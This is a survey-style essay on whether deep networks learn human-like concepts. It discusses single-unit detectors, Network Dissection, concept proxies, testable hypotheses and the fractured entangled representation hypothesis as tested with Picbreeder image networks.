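### Object categories without object labels

López-Rubio (2021) argues that networks discover categories of natural objects without human supervision. The proposed reason, quoted in Boge's *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), is that networks learn visual concepts "because they are useful as intermediate steps" towards their final goal. Freiesleben notes that López-Rubio relies on Network Dissection and related work with image generators.

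The evidence that useful intermediate steps become features is stronger than the evidence that this happens "without human supervision". In the scene networks, the objects with the most units tended to be those that best identified a scene, as we would expect. But those networks were trained with scene labels, and the label "bedroom" carries a lot of information about beds. Self-supervised networks, which had no human labels, developed relatively few object detectors. The face unit of Le and colleagues and the tree units of the church generator are better examples of unsupervised features, since both formed without class labels.

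López-Rubio does not claim that these categories are concepts in a demanding sense, and acknowledges that people's biases affect how they interpret units.

### Calling a unit "airplane"

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, uses an undemanding notion of concepts, in which having a concept is an ability that does not require consciousness. Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, the collection of things it applies to, from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. For example, the meaning of "cat" includes that a cat is an animal and usually has fur.

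By this standard, networks seem to learn some meaning. A scene network that develops an aeroplane detector while learning to recognise airfields and hangars has picked up a relation between aeroplanes and those places. But this argument assumes that the unit really detects aeroplanes, and Räz gives two reasons for doubt:

- **Indeterminate reference.** The network may respond to "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where people see a plane. The same region of an image fits both descriptions. Räz connects this to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that examples do not fix what a word refers to.
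- **A bad lot.** Network Dissection chooses the best label from a fixed list. If the correct description is not on the list, even the best label is wrong.

Experiments can reduce both problems. Researchers could test the unit on shiny tubes that are not aeroplanes and on aeroplanes that are not shiny, much as Cammarata and colleagues used drawings to distinguish curves from other shapes. Experiments cannot fully resolve Quine's problem, because some descriptions fit exactly the same images. For example, no photograph could show whether a unit detects aeroplanes or all the visible parts of aeroplanes. The network would behave identically in either case, so this uncertainty matters little for predicting what it does.

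Räz recommends combining methods, since agreement between independent methods is more convincing than a result from one. Feature visualisation depends on optimisation, for example, whereas concept activation vectors do not. The two methods are not fully independent, though. If every example image of an aeroplane shows a shiny tube, a concept vector could pick out tubes, and an optimised image of a tube might still look like an aeroplane to a person. Räz also proposes using artificial images with labels for the parts as well as the classes. This addresses the problem more directly, because the experimenter can vary tubes and aeroplanes separately.

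### Freiesleben's case against single units

Freiesleben counts something as a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Freiesleben's argument that networks learn some human concepts starts with transfer learning, in which engineers reuse part of a trained network for a new task. This often works with little new data, so the features cannot all be quirks of the original photographs. Transfer alone does not show that people share these features, since patterns invisible to people can also help to classify new images. Freiesleben therefore adds evidence from concept activation vectors that a network uses the colour red to recognise fire engines.

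Adversarial examples are evidence against the idea that networks learn only human concepts. If slight noise makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon, the network weighs features differently from people, because for a person the panda's shape would outweigh any gibbon-like texture. Freiesleben speculates that many more concepts are useful for prediction than people use.

The final step concerns single units, which Freiesleben judges by coactivation and functional role. The argument makes several points against them:

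- Even the best examples in *Network Dissection* have an IoU of about 0.3, and the cut-off is only 0.04.
- Up to 37 units in one ResNet match "airplane", while only about a quarter of the labelled concepts match any unit.
- Removing a unit lowered accuracy on the affected class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.
- Networks can perform well when training discourages selective units.

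The argument from low IoU scores is the weakest of these points, since even a perfectly selective unit could not score near 1 for most concepts. An ordinary network may also rely on selective units even if another network can work without them.

The 37 aeroplane units are good evidence against a single unit for "airplane". But Freiesleben also predicts that removing all 37 would probably reduce the network's ability to detect aeroplanes only slightly. Experiments by Bau, Zhu and colleagues, which Freiesleben does not cite, give reason to doubt this. When they removed 20 of 512 units from a VGG network, its recognition of ski resorts fell almost to chance. They chose those units by how much damage their removal caused, not by their labels, so the result does not refute the prediction. It does show that small losses from removing single units are not enough to predict the effect of removing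 a whole group.

Freiesleben describes Räz as finding the evidence for concepts in single units compelling. Räz is more cautious than that, calling the detection methods unreliable and accepting that concepts have distributed representations, so the two largely agree on this question.

### Concept proxies

Boge argues that networks have substitutes for concepts, called functional concept proxies. A functional concept proxy is a part of a network, or a pattern of activity in it, that plays the same causal role as a concept in some set of tasks but not in every other task. For example, a proxy for the concept "dog" might enable a network to label photographs of dogs correctly but not to use the connection between dogs and legs in an unfamiliar problem.

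Boge gives two reasons for not calling these features "concepts". First, concepts may depend on consciousness, and there is little evidence that networks are conscious. Second, people can keep enriching a concept. A biology student may start with a vague idea of epigenetics, then connect it to prions, diabetes and much else. Boge doubts that minimising a single fixed loss function can produce this flexibility, but expects the case for real concepts to be stronger for systems with several kinds of input.

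Boge's definition of a proxy is broad enough that Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has one for "person", although its designers put it there. Deep networks, by contrast, develop proxies during training, perhaps including some for features that no person has a concept of. The definition also makes it too easy to call something a mere proxy. A lamp detector in an image classifier cannot help anyone discuss the history of lamps, so it fails some task outside its set of tasks however well it detects lamps. Boge's case therefore depends on the kinds of mistakes networks make, especially when a small change to a familiar task reveals a missing connection.

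Boge presents this position as more cautious than Buckner's, but the two disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Buckner claims only that networks form subjective representations of categories. He does not try to show that they have concepts in the sense of the logician Gottlob Frege, which require objective standards of correctness and agreement between people. Boge and Buckner could accept the same measurements of a network and still disagree about how much to call conceptual.

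### Claims that evidence could refute

In another 2020 paper, Leavitt and Morcos argued that research on concepts in networks relies too much on intuition and too little on testable hypotheses. Freiesleben quotes their advice: "One's skepticism should be proportional to the feeling of intuitiveness." An image with a recognisable dog's head feels like an explanation, which can discourage people from looking for contrary evidence.

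Duede's *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) describes a related confusion over the word "represents." Researchers who say that a unit represents lamps may mean that it has a certain function in the network, or that it stands for lamps as a map stands for a city. Evidence that the unit has this function does not establish that it stands for anything.

Several of the philosophical claims do lead to hypotheses that could fail:

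| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The layers bring images of one category closer together (Buckner) | The images remain as mixed with other categories as they were in the pixels |
| A unit detects aeroplanes (Räz's example) | It responds just as strongly to other shiny tubes |
| Removing all the aeroplane units does little harm (Freiesleben) | The network can no longer recognise most aeroplanes |
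| A network's substitute for "dog" lacks connections to related concepts (Boge) | The network uses those connections correctly in unfamiliar tasks |

No such result could refute the claim that concepts require consciousness, because it concerns what the word should mean.

Leavitt and Morcos's complaint fits the early reliance on optimised images well. It applies less to work whose tests could have failed. For the curve detectors, researchers made predictions about drawn shapes and rebuilt the units by hand. In other experiments, people had to predict a unit's response.

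### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) challenge the usual assumption that a network performs well because it has learned well-organised features. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce representations that are fractured, meaning that the network handles one regularity through several separate mechanisms, and entangled, meaning that things that should be independent affect one another.

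Suppose a network draws a symmetrical picture whose brightness is 2|x| at a distance x to the left or right of the centre. It could do this in two ways:

$$\text{shared: } 2\,|x| \qquad\qquad \text{fractured: } 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The shared and fractured versions produce identical pictures. Changing the 2 to a 3 in the shared version brightens both sides equally. In the fractured version, changing one of the weights from 2 to 3 brightens only one side, because nothing in the network makes the two sides match.

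Kumar and colleagues compared such networks using images from Picbreeder, a former website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took a pixel's coordinates and returned its colour. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor chose favourites, and an evolutionary algorithm randomly changed the favourites' networks to produce the next generation. The search was open-ended, with no fixed target. One result was a picture of a skull.

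The researchers converted the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent over 100,000 steps. The two networks' pictures looked the same. Because each network draws only one picture, they could display every hidden neuron's activity as an image and compare the networks completely.

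In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and some neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. Changing a single weight could make the skull open its mouth or wink. The trained network contained a patchwork of irregular patterns that became symmetrical only at the output, and changing its weights distorted the skull. Similar differences appeared for a butterfly and an apple. For the apple, one weight in the Picbreeder network moved only the stem, whereas weights in the trained network tended to alter several things at once.

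They checked two other explanations for the disorder. Networks with only ReLU units were also disorganised, so the unusual mixture of activation functions was not responsible. Examining directions instead of single neurons made the trained skull network look slightly more orderly, but changes along random directions still distorted the picture.

This is strong evidence that very differently organised networks can produce identical outputs, but weaker evidence about why the networks differ. Visitors to Picbreeder kept pictures they found interesting, which may have favoured networks whose pictures changed in orderly ways. Symmetry also appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything resembling a skull. The gradient-descent network, by contrast, learned only from the finished image. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the evolutionary algorithm also produced more bloated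 networks when given a fixed target image, so the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

#### Whether this applies to image classifiers

The experiments did not test an image classifier, and there are reasons to expect different results from one. A convolutional layer applies the same filter on the left and right of an image, so it cannot learn a separate wheel detector for each side the way the skull network learned each half separately. A classifier is also trained on over a million photographs, while each of these networks learned one picture. Kumar and colleagues accept that other architectures and more data might reduce the problem.

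Some results from earlier experiments resemble fracture. InceptionV1 has separate units for dogs' heads that face left and right, and the scene network has six units for different lamps. On the divide-and-conquer account, these are useful specialized units whose outputs later layers combine. They would count as fractured only if the network also computed something the cases share, such as whether fur is present, separately for each case instead of once. The dog-head circuit merges its two orientations, but nobody has measured how much computation it duplicates.

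The evidence on entanglement is also mixed. Polysemantic units fit the hypothesis, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that they are probably a consequence of entanglement, but superposition can also produce them. In the church generator, a network trained by gradient descent, switching off the tree units left the buildings intact. The skull network responded to changes in a less orderly way, although researchers had selected the church generator's units because they matched trees.

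A larger model's answers would not be enough to test the hypothesis. Kumar and colleagues report that the language model GPT-3 added up pencils and pens correctly but not chickens and ducks, which they take as a sign of fracture. GPT-4 got both right, but they allow that its representations might still be fractured. Researchers therefore have to examine the networks themselves. One experiment that Kumar and colleagues propose would train a single network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight and eventually vastly more, to see whether variety leads it to represent the skulls' symmetry only once.
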